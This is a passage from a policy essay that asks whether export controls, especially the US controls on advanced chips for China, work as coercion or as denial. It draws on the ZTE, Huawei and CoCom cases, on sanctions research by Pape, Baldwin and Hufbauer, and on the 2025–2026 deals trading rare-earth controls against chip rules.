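Officials also use "denial" to mean refusing a single licence. A ministry that rejects an application to export a submarine engine has denied the licence, but it has reduced the navy's capability only if no other engine reaches the shipyard. The "presumption of denial" in American rules uses the word in this administrative sense. The Commerce Department can also issue a broader "denial order", which bars a company from taking part in any transaction under US export rules. Despite its name, a denial order can be used to coerce.

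### Three tests

The same ban can serve any of these strategies, so a list of banned goods does not show which one the sender is pursuing. Schelling noted that coercion and brute force often differ in purpose rather than in means, and a sender's purpose is hard to observe. Kim's comparison of containment with sanctions suggests three questions an outsider can ask.

One way to tell coercion from containment is to ask whether there is a demand the target could meet. India wanted Nepal to stop buying Chinese weapons, and Nepal could do that. Containment may come with no clear demand, or with one the target could not realistically accept, such as disbanding its army.

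The test for distinguishing coercion from denial is whether the sender would lift the measure in return for a particular act by the target. Kim observes that sanctions carry a provision for their removal, whereas measures meant to reduce a rival's capacity are difficult to remove. Kilcrease found that in American technology-denial campaigns, the government did not expect the target to stop seeking military advantage and did not link relief to a change in the target's behaviour. Senders also abandon denial once they no longer fear the target. CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, but this does not mean they had offered to lift the embargo in return for a Soviet concession.

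*Does the measure still serve its purpose if the target never yields?* If Nepal had kept buying the weapons, India's border closure would have gained India only a reputation for carrying out threats. The embargo on the Soviet bloc could serve its purpose without any Soviet concession. This question is usually the most informative, because a politician can easily attach a demand to a restriction the government wants anyway, or hint at relief it will never grant.

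### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, illegally shipped American goods to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 it agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties and a suspended denial order, which the Commerce Department could activate if ZTE broke the settlement. The department did so on April 15, 2018. ZTE had falsely told officials that it was disciplining the employees responsible, when it had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). By early May ZTE had announced that its main operations had stopped, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Announces Sanctions Deal with China's ZTE* (2018).

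Under a new settlement in June, ZTE had to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, and accept a department-selected compliance team for ten years. It also replaced its entire board and senior leadership. The department said in *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) that it wanted to modify ZTE's behaviour.

By the first two tests, this was coercion. ZTE could meet the terms, and the department had committed to ending the ban once the money was in place, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) confirms. The department also kept the threat of claiming the escrowed money and imposing a new ten-year ban if ZTE breaks the terms during the ten years.

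The result of the third test is less clear. If ZTE had refused and the ban had stayed, the company might well have collapsed. That would have ended its illegal sales and removed a network supplier that many American officials distrusted, so an official who cared mainly about denial could have preferred that outcome to a settlement. According to Thompson Hine, President Trump announced on May 13 that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials.

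There was also some doubt about whom Washington was bargaining with. In April the department had described the ban as unrelated to any trade action. Kilcrease notes that it lifted the ban after a call between Trump and Xi, reportedly while Trump was trying to ease tensions to get a trade deal. Schelling had noticed that an act can be coercion at one level and brute force at another. German bombs in 1940 might frighten Londoners into fleeing, but for Churchill's government they were a practical problem of disrupted transport and late workers. The ban forced ZTE's managers to make a decision, while for Beijing it meant the possible loss of a large company, which Trump could offer to restore. ZTE was close to ruin and gave up money and managers, but the Chinese state gave up no known technology programme, so ZTE's surrender is weak evidence that such pressure can change Chinese policy.

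Huawei's case also began with Iran but never reached a comparable settlement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment accusing Huawei of violating American sanctions on Iran. It imposed a presumption of denial and set no terms for Huawei to regain access. An interagency committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, which makes relief hard to promise.

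The listing took effect on May 16, 2019, and within about a week the administration had sent conflicting signals. A temporary licence allowed limited dealings with Huawei to continue for 90 days from May 20. *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019) explains that the licence gave network operators time to make other arrangements, so it was not a reward for a concession. *Trump says dangerous Huawei may be included in U.S.-China trade deal* (The Japan Times, 2019) reports that on May 23 Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" from a military standpoint, then said he could imagine including it in a trade deal. Only the Chinese government could have met a demand made as part of such a deal.

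In 2020 the emphasis moved to what Huawei could make. The company was designing its own chips with American software and having foreign factories produce them on American equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced controls on those chips in May, and the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort". In August the department extended the controls to other foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Ross promised to impede Huawei's efforts to obtain them, according to *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. Replacing American technology does not violate sanctions on Iran, but it matters to a sender that wants to limit what the company can produce or to preserve its own leverage.

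Kilcrease describes a continuing argument over whether the listing was meant to punish sanctions violations, to slow Huawei's advance in 5G mobile networks while American firms kept some of their sales, or to destroy the company. The department licensed less sensitive sales and tightly restricted goods for 5G, which fits the second aim much better than the third. Huawei's survival is a failure only if the aim was to destroy it. The confusion over aims also made it harder for Washington to persuade allies to adopt matching restrictions.

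### Arms and nuclear technology

An arms embargo on a country at war usually comes with a demand that it stop fighting, and the sender may well lift the embargo after a peace settlement, so by the first two tests it looks like coercion. But the embargo also reduces the number of shells and missiles that reach the front, which has value even if the target fights to the end. Western controls on technology for Russia's war in Ukraine combine coercion and denial in this way. If the target stops fighting because shortages convince it that it cannot win, the embargo has achieved coercion by denial. A sender that fears another war may keep the embargo after the peace, which is plain denial.

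Controls on nuclear technology are mixed in another way. They are conditional for reactors and close to plain denial for the most dangerous equipment. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) explains that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, keep lists of products with nuclear uses to guide their own export rules. The members generally require a buyer without nuclear weapons to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. A government that does so can buy a reactor. But suppliers are far more reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, even to a country that accepts inspections, because such plants can also produce material for bombs.

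South Korea gave up a reprocessing plant in 1975, in one of the few cases Pape counts as a success. This was coercion, because South Korea had to agree. If every supplier had refused to sell it the plant, that would have been denial, and its agreement would have been unnecessary.

### When the two aims conflict

A sender can pursue coercion and denial with the same measure until the target offers a concession. A sender that values denial for its own sake will then be reluctant to grant relief. In the invented dispute over a weapons programme, even a 30 percent chance that the sanctions would stay after a concession was enough to make the government hold out. If the target is certain that the controls will stay even if it concedes, no loss is large enough to make it concede. Schelling made the same point about threats of violence, arguing that the prospect of certain death may stun the victim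 but leaves no choice to make.

Keeping a promise of relief weakens denial in turn, because the target gets the goods and the sender cannot take back a delivered machine if the target later breaks the deal. Just Security warns that using export controls as a general bargaining tool creates the impression that governments can trade national security for commercial gain. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China agreed in June 2025 to license rare earths in exchange for several American steps, including lifting new controls and permitting licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips. CSIS regards the measures the two governments had adopted against each other as mere bargaining chips. Lifting a control that never had a security purpose does not weaken denial, but a buyer of AI chips keeps the computing power even if the bargain collapses.

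The conflict between coercion and denial is sharper for some demands than for others. If the sender asks the target to dismantle the programme that the controls hold back, and can verify that it has done so, compliance achieves the aim of denial and the sender gives up little by lifting the controls. But if the sender asks the target to buy more of its farm goods, lifting the controls in return gives the target the capability that the sender had been withholding.

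Coercion and denial also call for different timing. Schelling wrote that brute force succeeds when a state uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best when the state holds it in reserve. A sender that wants leverage should therefore keep selling and threaten to stop, while one that wants denial should stop early, before the target has built up a stock. Once sales stop, the target has a stronger reason to develop its own supply, and the more it succeeds, the less a later threat can hurt it. One contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate about export controls, calls them "a self-inflicted wound" for an America that wants to keep its leverage over China. This is a serious objection to cutting off sales to coerce a target. If the aim is denial, the loss of leverage may be acceptable, provided that the target's own version arrives later or works less well than the one it could have bought.

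## Whether the record of sanctions counts against denial

The poor record of sanctions suggests a quick argument against the chip controls:

1. Sanctions seldom succeed.
2. The chip controls are a kind of sanction.
3. So the chip controls will probably fail.

The general form of this argument is decades old. In *What's Wrong With Trade Sanctions*, a Cato Institute paper, Bartlett (1985) opposed sanctions on South Africa, arguing that sanctions had nearly always failed. His examples ranged from Thomas Jefferson's 1807 embargo on trade with Europe to American limits on technology for the Soviet Union.

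The studies behind the claim that sanctions seldom succeed mostly record whether a government changed its policy. The chip controls will very likely fail in that sense, but this is no objection for someone who only wants to keep EUV machines out of Chinese factories. If "fail" instead means that the controls will leave China as capable as it would have been without them, the studies don't support the conclusion, because they mostly measured changes in policy rather than capability. If sanctions leave a government with four submarines instead of twenty, they still count as a failure in these studies as long as the government keeps its claim to the island.

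The meaning of "sanction" also shifts in this argument. Pape counts five successes under a definition that excludes strategic embargoes, so a control meant purely for denial is not a sanction in his sense. Kilcrease's broader definition covers the chip controls, but it also covers many measures that Pape never counted. The argument works only if the success rate comes from the narrow definition and the chip controls are classed as sanctions under the broad one.

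The Allies blockaded Germany in the First World War both to weaken its army and to make its people press for surrender. Pape calls the blockade a success as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's military defeat, but a failure as a sanction, because the German government held out until its military position was hopeless.

None of this shows that denial works. The record of sanctions would still count against the chip controls if the factors that make sanctions fail also make denial fail.

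### Which causes of failure carry over

Pape attributes the failure of sanctions mainly to nationalism, which makes people willing to endure considerable hardship before giving in to foreigners. Hufbauer and colleagues quote Mussolini, who promised in 1935 to meet the League of Nations' sanctions with discipline, sobriety and sacrifice. Such resolve can defeat coercion, but it does not by itself replace a denied good such as a machine tool. It affects denial only indirectly, because a determined government will spend more on a replacement or may fight for one. According to Bartlett, the United States supplied 80 percent of Japan's oil until it froze Japanese assets in July 1941. Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and seizing the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

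Hufbauer and colleagues also blame "black knights", powerful allies that make up the target's losses, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. An ally can help a target withstand coercion with cash, because money offsets an economic loss as well as goods do. But to defeat denial, the ally has to supply the missing good or a substitute, so a rich ally that cannot make EUV machines is little help to a country that needs one.

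Other suppliers are a greater danger to denial than to coercion. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union. Bartlett reports that the Soviet Union imported only 1 percent less grain than had been forecast before the embargo, while American grain exports were about as large as expected. American grain went to countries that usually bought it elsewhere, and their usual suppliers sold to the Soviet Union instead. The embargo failed to deny the Soviet Union grain or to get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan. In 1981 and 1982 the United States tried to withhold equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and Bartlett quotes an assessment that this neither stopped nor appreciably delayed the pipeline.

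Cases like these count directly against denial, although many countries grow grain, whereas only one company makes commercial EUV machines. Coercion can still work when some goods get through, since a target that pays more for its imports still suffers, but a single willing seller may be enough to defeat denial of a machine that a country needs only in small numbers. Hufbauer and colleagues add that the spread of technology has made unilateral export controls weaker than they were just after the Second World War, even for very sophisticated goods.

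The effect of smuggling depends on how much of the good the target needs. A few samples may be enough to study a design, but a large data centre needs thousands of chips. Bartlett thought the Soviet Union's steady success in obtaining American technology was the best evidence of how hard such controls are to enforce. But a country can obtain a technology without benefiting much from it. In recent research on CoCom, Geloso and Ritschl found that industrial espionage brought the Soviet bloc observable but small gains (summarised in Broadberry and Harrison 2025, *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work*).

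Home-made substitutes are probably the most serious threat. A substitute makes it easier for a target to hold out against coercion, but it defeats denial entirely if it is good enough and arrives soon enough. Bartlett recounts that South Africa bought 60 percent of its arms abroad before the United Nations (UN) arms embargo of the 1960s and made 90 percent itself by 1985. It made many of these weapons under licence from countries such as France and Israel, so it still relied partly on foreign designs. Rhodesia, too, learned in ten years to make most of what it had imported, but not oil or industrial machinery. The machinery exception is relevant because chipmaking equipment is some of the most complicated industrial machinery in existence.

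Indigenisation can even make a target more vulnerable to losing its remaining imports. Broadberry and Harrison describe how Germany, Italy and Japan cut their imports in the 1930s to prepare for a blockade. They stopped importing the goods that were easiest to make or do without, so their remaining imports were increasingly goods they could not produce at any price, such as oil and high-quality iron ore. Their total trade fell, but losing one more shipload hurt them more than before. A high share of domestic equipment in a target's factories may therefore reveal little about whether it can replace the last few imported machines.

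A government can also protect its priorities by shifting a shortage onto others. This weakens coercion because the decision-makers don't suffer, and denial because the uses the sender most wants to stop may be the last to go short. In 1943 Allied bombers destroyed half of Germany's ball-bearing industry at Schweinfurt, with no visible effect on war production. The economist Mançur Olson explained that Germany had large stocks of bearings and had been using many of them for things it could do without. Similarly, a government with far fewer chips than it wants might still give its armed forces all they ask for. The controls would then slow the country's AI industry but have little effect on its military.

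Spelling out these causes makes the argument from sanctions much better. It now holds that denial will fail if other countries sell the good, or if the target can soon make its own or shift the shortage away from the uses that matter. But the argument no longer depends on how often sanctions succeed. A critic who can show that China will soon have a good substitute for the machines has a strong case even if sanctions usually work. Without such evidence, the fact that two thirds of sanctions fail gives the critic little help.

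### How denial fares when researchers score it

Some researchers have scored aims that look like denial. Bartlett reprints a table from the first edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, published in 1985, with 2 successes and 8 failures among attempts to impair a target's military. The 1990 edition has the same numbers, and its two successes are the two world wars. Pape attributes both outcomes to military force. The third edition has more cases and a better rate:

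| Sender's goal | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| A change of regime, or democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

These figures are weak evidence that weakening an army is about as hard as bringing down a government, because few of the nine successes are clear cases of denial. Four come from wars that the sender won, against Germany in the First World War, Germany and Japan in the Second, and Argentina in 1982. The other five are campaigns against nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, North Korea and Iraq. In all but Iraq, the main achievement was a government's agreement to give up or freeze something, which is coercion.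 Pape doesn't count Taiwan as a success, because it went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop.

Iraq is the case closest to denial, and Hufbauer and colleagues score the sanctions against it separately for each aim. The threshold for success is again 9. The attempt to get Iraq out of Kuwait scores 2, the attempt to bring down Saddam Hussein after the Gulf War scores 1, and the attempt to weaken Iraq's military after the war scores 9. The sanctions failed as coercion. But the restrictions on Iraq's oil income, together with occasional force, gave UN inspectors the leverage to find and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear facilities, and the shortage of money helped to prevent Saddam from rebuilding them. Outsiders learned how well this had worked only after the American invasion of 2003. The inspectors and the air strikes share the credit with the sanctions, under which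 Iraqi civilians suffered terribly.

Sanctions may also have achieved a good deal of denial in some of the 20 failures. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all continued their nuclear programmes despite sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues score these cases as failures, but write that the lack of key components such as centrifuges has "no doubt added years" to each programme. They don't estimate the length of the delay, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but delay is what a strategic embargo is supposed to achieve.

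The definition of success changed between editions. In 1990, as Pape quotes them, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged sanctions by changes in the target's policies and capabilities. The 2007 edition judged them by changes in its policies, behaviour or regime. Dropping capabilities makes the definition better suited to a study of coercion but makes the book a worse guide to denial.

CoCom illustrates how much depends on such choices. Hufbauer and colleagues score its result 3, meaning that the West partly got what it wanted, and the sanctions' contribution 2, meaning little or none. The product is 6, which counts as a failure, but one more point for contribution would have made it a success. The parallel embargo on China scores only 2.

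Those scores are also not mainly about withholding weapons technology. Hufbauer and colleagues leave most national security export controls out of their data, and they include CoCom only because they believe its members also wanted to damage the Soviet economy. They judge that the lack of critical components held back particular Soviet and Chinese weapons, but that the broader restrictions hurt the two economies far less than communist mismanagement did. CoCom's low score therefore largely reflects how it performed as economic warfare. The strategic embargo, the measure most like the chip controls, is mostly missing from the best-known data on sanctions, so those data cannot provide a success rate for it.

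The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, addressed the problem of mixed aims by judging sanctions against each aim separately. It studied UN sanctions since the early 1990s that restricted particular people, groups or goods instead of whole economies. It asked whether each round of sanctions had coerced the target into changing its behaviour, constrained its ability to do what the UN had forbidden, or signalled that the target had broken an international norm. The researchers judged the sanctions effective at coercion in about 10 percent of cases, and at constraint and signalling in a little over a quarter each.

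This is the best direct evidence that restrictions can limit a target's capability more than the record of coercion suggests. Constraint still failed in most cases, though, so the evidence gives little reason for optimism. The UN's targets were also mostly governments and armed groups in poor countries at war, and they could buy rifles and move money in many places. China has far more engineers and money than they had but far fewer possible sellers of what it wants, so neither percentage is a sensible forecast for the chip controls.

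### What three centuries of economic attack suggest

Broadberry and Harrison introduce a book of eight case studies, from the naval wars between England and France after 1688 to the sanctions on Rhodesia and South Africa. They use "economic warfare" only for armed attacks on an economy, such as blockade and bombing, so a peacetime embargo like CoCom is a sanction in their terms. They don't calculate a success rate, because they think the cases of economic warfare are too few and too varied.

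In their account, a country that loses an important import to such an attack first runs down its stocks, finds substitutes and gives up the least important uses. Little seems to happen, and people who expected a collapse conclude that the attack has failed. But every substitute uses up resources, leaving the country with less in reserve for the next shortage. If the attack goes on, the losses fall on civilians until they cannot or will not give up any more.

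The attack is seldom the only thing that depletes those reserves. Before the First World War, Germany imported about 20 percent of the calories its people ate, and many Germans went hungry during the wartime blockade. But the fall in domestic food production was three to five times as large as the loss of imports, because the army and the arms industry had taken men, horses and fertiliser from the farms. Blaming the hunger on the blockade alone would therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

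If Broadberry and Harrison are right, a lack of visible damage in the first few years is weak evidence that an embargo has failed. But the same argument could excuse any embargo that has no effect, since its defenders can always say that the costs are still building up. Those defenders need to show the costs, in lost output or in money and engineers diverted from other work.

Broadberry and Harrison's most discouraging conclusion is that economic pressure generally worked only alongside military force or a credible threat of it. In most of the book's wartime cases, success meant helping to defeat an enemy, and in most of its peacetime cases it meant restraining an aggressor or ending white rule. These are larger tasks than keeping a technology from a rival. Force helped by closing off the target's alternatives, such as finding new allies or conquering oilfields. When very few firms make a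 product, their governments can agree to close off some of those alternatives without a war, though they cannot stop the target from developing its own version.

The case most like the chip controls is CoCom. According to the chapter on it, its economic effects were observable but relatively small, and much smaller than the damage from central planning. That suggests technology embargoes can have some effect without any fighting, but perhaps not much. China may also adapt better than the Soviet Union did. Broadberry and Harrison find that richer, more diversified economies with freer markets coped best with economic attack, and China today is ahead of where the Soviet bloc was on all three counts.

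Military force may depend on economic pressure too. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, points out that countries at war stop trading with each other so automatically that hardly anyone gives the embargo credit. If Germany and Japan had been able to buy American oil throughout the Second World War, the Allied armies would have had a much harder time. Pape gives sanctions no credit for the Allied victory and says only that blockade is a normal weapon of war.

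### Baldwin against Pape

Their disagreement over the world war is part of a longer argument about how to judge any tool of foreign policy. Baldwin thinks a success rate by itself is nearly useless to a government. *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy* (Baldwin 2000) makes a comparison with baseball, where a player who gets a hit 35 percent of the time is a star. Whether 35 percent is low for sanctions depends on how often the alternatives work. Baldwin cites estimates that states which start wars win between 40 and 72 percent of the time, but distrusts them because they mostly ignore what the wars cost.

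On this view, a rational government considers how effective a policy will be, for which goals, at what cost, and compared with what alternatives. A policy with a poor chance of success may therefore still be the best one available. Suppose export controls would cost a country $2 billion, and a programme to speed up its own research would cost $10 billion and do more to keep it ahead. The government should compare the research programme with the controls plus whatever the other $8 billion would buy.

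A state that imposes sanctions can also have several goals and achieve each of them only in part. Baldwin notes that during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the United States wanted to get Iraq out of Kuwait, keep Israel out of the fighting, win UN support and discourage other aggressors. He criticises Pape for classing outcomes only as success or failure. This criticism is clearly correct for denial, because a target that gets a machine six years late, or gets half as many as it wanted, fits neither category.

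Pape wants each aim of sanctions studied separately, since what makes a sanction popular at home may be unrelated to what makes a foreign government give in. He and Baldwin disagree most sharply over Baldwin's view that a sanction partly succeeds if it harms a target for refusing to comply. Pape thinks no policy could fail by that standard.

Baldwin answers with an example from Schelling in which someone buys a bullet and the intended victim buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was cheap, the money for the bullet was wasted, but if it was expensive, the bullet was a splendid investment because it forced the victim to spend so much on protection. This is a good defence of counting costs, but in making it Baldwin concedes much of Pape's argument. The attacker can lose this exchange, so whether imposing a cost is even a partial success depends on what each side paid.

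The distinction matters for export controls because imposing a cost is easy to confuse with denial. Say a country wants a machine that it could buy abroad for $2 billion. The sender blocks the sale, and the country spends $10 billion to build an equally good machine by the same date. The sender has cost the country $8 billion, but it would have achieved denial only if the machine had arrived late or worked badly. If the country would otherwise have spent the extra money on missiles, the sender may still benefit, but through economic warfare rather than denial. The sender may end up worse off if the country then starts selling its machine to the sender's old customers.

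Pape is right that each aim needs its own test, and that it must be possible for a policy to fail that test. Baldwin is right that a government should consider more than the result, because a policy can pass and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, or fail and still be better than the alternatives.

Baldwin also insists that scholars should judge a policy by what policymakers wanted, not by whatever goal proves achievable. As Baldwin puts it, telling someone who wants to cross a river to stay on this side is not advice on how to succeed. By the same rule, if Washington set out to change Chinese policy and failed, defenders of the chip controls cannot call them a success by saying later that denial was the only goal all along.

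## Which standard the chip controls were made to meet

Under Baldwin's rule, defenders of the chip controls can appeal to denial only if denial was the aim from the start. Statements from 2022 mostly suggest that it was. Three weeks before the October controls, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for certain key technologies and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

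The change affects licensing. Under a sliding scale, an official can approve the sale of an older chip once a better one comes out, because the lead over China stays about the same. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the official has reason to refuse any chip better than what China can make, however old it is.

Sullivan said the controls on Russia had shown that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, degrade what they could do on the battlefield. Imposing costs can serve coercion, but Sullivan named nothing that China could do to have the restrictions lifted. According to Kilcrease, key officials in the Biden administration thought American policy could not change China, which comes close to rejecting coercion outright. They thought it should instead defend American interests and shape the conditions in which China operates.

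### Several aims, several tests

When the Commerce Department announced the October 2022 rules, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to commit human rights abuses. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the stated purpose more broadly, as keeping China from developing a chip industry that could compete with American and allied firms at the most advanced level.

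In March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament three reasons for the Dutch controls. The government wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The same month, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his country's controls were meant to prevent military use of the technology and were not aimed at any particular country. Neither minister asked China to change a policy.

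| Declared aim | Who declared it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker military uses | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan | Chinese weapons and planning systems arrive later or work less well than they would have |
| A lead in chips | The United States | The best Chinese chips are far behind the best American ones |
| No advanced chip industry in China | The United States | Chinese factories make few or no advanced chips |
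| Fewer human rights abuses | The United States | Chinese authorities have less capacity for surveillance and repression |
| Technological leadership and independence | The Netherlands | Dutch firms stay ahead, and the country avoids risky dependencies |

Later American policy added the goal of leading in AI itself. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips as an effort to keep the American edge in AI.

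A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. If China's military gets scarce chips first, for instance, the controls may hold back the country's AI industry but barely affect the military. If Chinese factories learn to make good chips but only in small numbers, the controls have begun to fail at preventing an advanced chip industry, even though Chinese AI companies are still short of computing power.

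The human rights aim fits the controls least well. A police force can run cameras and databases on chips far below the thresholds, so blocking only the most advanced chips probably does little to limit surveillance. Washington could also have pursued this aim with a coercive demand, such as closing detention camps in exchange for licences, but it did not.

Judging the controls by America's lead raises another difficulty, because the lead can grow for reasons unrelated to the controls. In the same speech, Sullivan promoted easier immigration for scientists and $52 billion in support for American chipmaking and research. If American companies pull ahead because of these measures, the United States gets the lead Sullivan wanted even if the controls don't delay China at all.

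These aims differ, but they are mainly aims of denial. The statements also make it harder to accuse the controls' defenders of changing the standard afterward, since officials were talking about capability and technological leads before anyone knew how China would respond.

### Twenty campaigns and eleven criteria

Kilcrease compares denial directly with other kinds of pressure in a study published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study covers five older embargoes, six modern sanctions campaigns, four attempts at technology denial and five uses of tariffs. Some countries appear twice because Kilcrease treats the periods before and after a major change in American policy as separate cases.

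Each case gets two kinds of assessment. The first is an overall rating of success, mixed or failure, based on whether the United States achieved its stated foreign policy or national security goal. The second is a check against eleven criteria that analysts commonly associate with effective pressure:

- Two concern strategy: whether the goals were clear and realistic, and whether military force was available to back them.
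- Six concern the design of the campaign: an effective chokepoint, reversibility, influence on the target's political incentives, alignment with allies, participation by other countries, and implementation.
- Three concern durability: international legitimacy, tolerable effects on the American economy, and the absence of countermeasures that would weaken American leverage in future.

Reversibility means that the United States linked the pressure to changes in the target's behaviour, so the target could expect relief if it complied. Political incentives means that the pressure was designed to make the target's leaders more likely to accept American demands. Both criteria come from coercion, and Kilcrease finds that they matter less to technology denial. There, the United States expected no concession and, until recently, treated the controls as "strictly nonnegotiable". A chokepoint, preferably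 one mostly under American control, mattered most to denial.

This is good evidence about what American officials were trying to do, but weaker evidence about what makes denial work, because only four of the twenty cases involve denial and Kilcrease chose the twenty to represent a range of methods, periods and results. The finding about reversibility also follows partly from the definition of denial, since a campaign that asks for no concession cannot fail for lack of a reward for conceding.

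The overall ratings also need careful reading, because a goal can be met by other means. Kilcrease gives the recent campaign against Venezuela partial credit for the removal of Nicolás Maduro, but points out that American forces, not sanctions, removed him.

Kilcrease adds that the second Trump administration has been more willing to negotiate than its predecessors, but that most of its reversals up to the time of the study were unilateral responses to domestic interests, with no demonstrable change in Chinese behaviour in return.

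### The affiliates rule and the rare earths

Until September 2025, a Chinese company on the Entity List could often buy restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule closed this gap by covering any firm at least half owned by listed companies, as American financial sanctions already did. Kilcrease reports that the rule could have extended the restrictions to more than 20,000 Chinese entities.

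Ten days after the announcement, China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, metals used in products from phones to fighter jets. The new rules even required licences for some goods made outside China with small amounts of Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. Kilcrease describes this as retaliation for the Affiliates Rule. That probably explains the timing, but Beijing had most likely prepared such a complicated system in advance, because ten days is very little time to draft one.

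Each government then suspended its new rule for a year from November 10, 2025. But the United States kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April 2025 for certain rare earths.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its two-month extension on November 9, 2026, the same day China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended its suspension of measures against 11 American entities. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) attributes that step to a consensus negotiators reached in New York and Washington in September.

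A related suspension covering gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite runs slightly longer. It now ends on January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A researcher at a Chinese trade institute told the newspaper that the extension showed "goodwill and flexibility". China's ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users has stayed in force throughout.

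The United States gave up the Affiliates Rule and got relief from Chinese restrictions that were newer than the rule. It did not get China to change its technology or military policy. The matching dates make it hard to believe that this was anything other than a trade of concessions, but the deal also covered tariffs and other matters, so nobody can say exactly what the United States got for the rule.

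From Beijing's side, the exchange looks more like successful coercion. China applied economic pressure, the United States suspended the measure that Beijing objected to, and China then eased the pressure. Kilcrease writes that the United States "was forced to pause" its rule. The episode counts against the view that economic pressure never changes policy.

Washington did not openly change its position on denial, since it suspended the rule without repealing it and never said that the gap was harmless. But it gave up some denial, because subsidiaries of listed companies could keep buying, and restoring the rule will not recover those goods. China loses much less by waiting because it can stop new mineral shipments at any time, though buyers may stockpile in the meantime.

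The short extension also preserves both threats, because each government can let its suspension expire in January if it dislikes how the talks are going. The Affiliates Rule therefore now has some value as leverage, whatever its original purpose.

### Selling chips again

The easing of the chip controls is harder to classify because officials gave different reasons for it. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. But he also told CNBC that the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

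The deal over magnets was a trade of concessions, while the sale of a fourth-best chip is a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. An official who believes in denial can still approve such a sale if the aim is to stay a few generations ahead. The argument about addiction could mean at least three things.

Allowing Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips could be preparation for coercion. If they build their systems around the chips, a later threat to cut off the supply will hurt more.

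Selling American chips to China could instead be an indirect form of denial. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, argued that American sales would take customers away from Huawei. A Chinese chipmaker with fewer customers has less money and less experience, so it may improve more slowly. In that case, the United States would be letting China buy more computing power now in the hope that China will make less of its own later.

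Finally, the aim could be to keep a market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that conceding China would be a disservice to the United States. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, similarly sees the administration's July 2025 order on exporting American AI technology as a move from restriction towards global market dominance, with the revenue paying for further research. The aim is still for America to lead, but by advancing faster instead of holding China back.

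The December 2025 decision on the H200 looks less like an exchange. President Trump announced that the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds but named no Chinese concession. To collect the money, the government routed the chips through the United States and charged a tariff on them there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A tariff raises revenue from a sale without reducing what the buyer can do with the chip, so it serves denial only if the higher price deters buyers.

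The H200 is also much more powerful than the H20, so approving it was a larger reversal, though still a partial one, because the administration kept blocking sales of Blackwell chips to China. In effect, it lowered its standard of denial from keeping the largest possible lead to keeping a lead of about one generation. The administration may have had commercial reasons or hoped for goodwill in the trade talks, but this was not coercion, because it asked nothing of the Chinese government in return.

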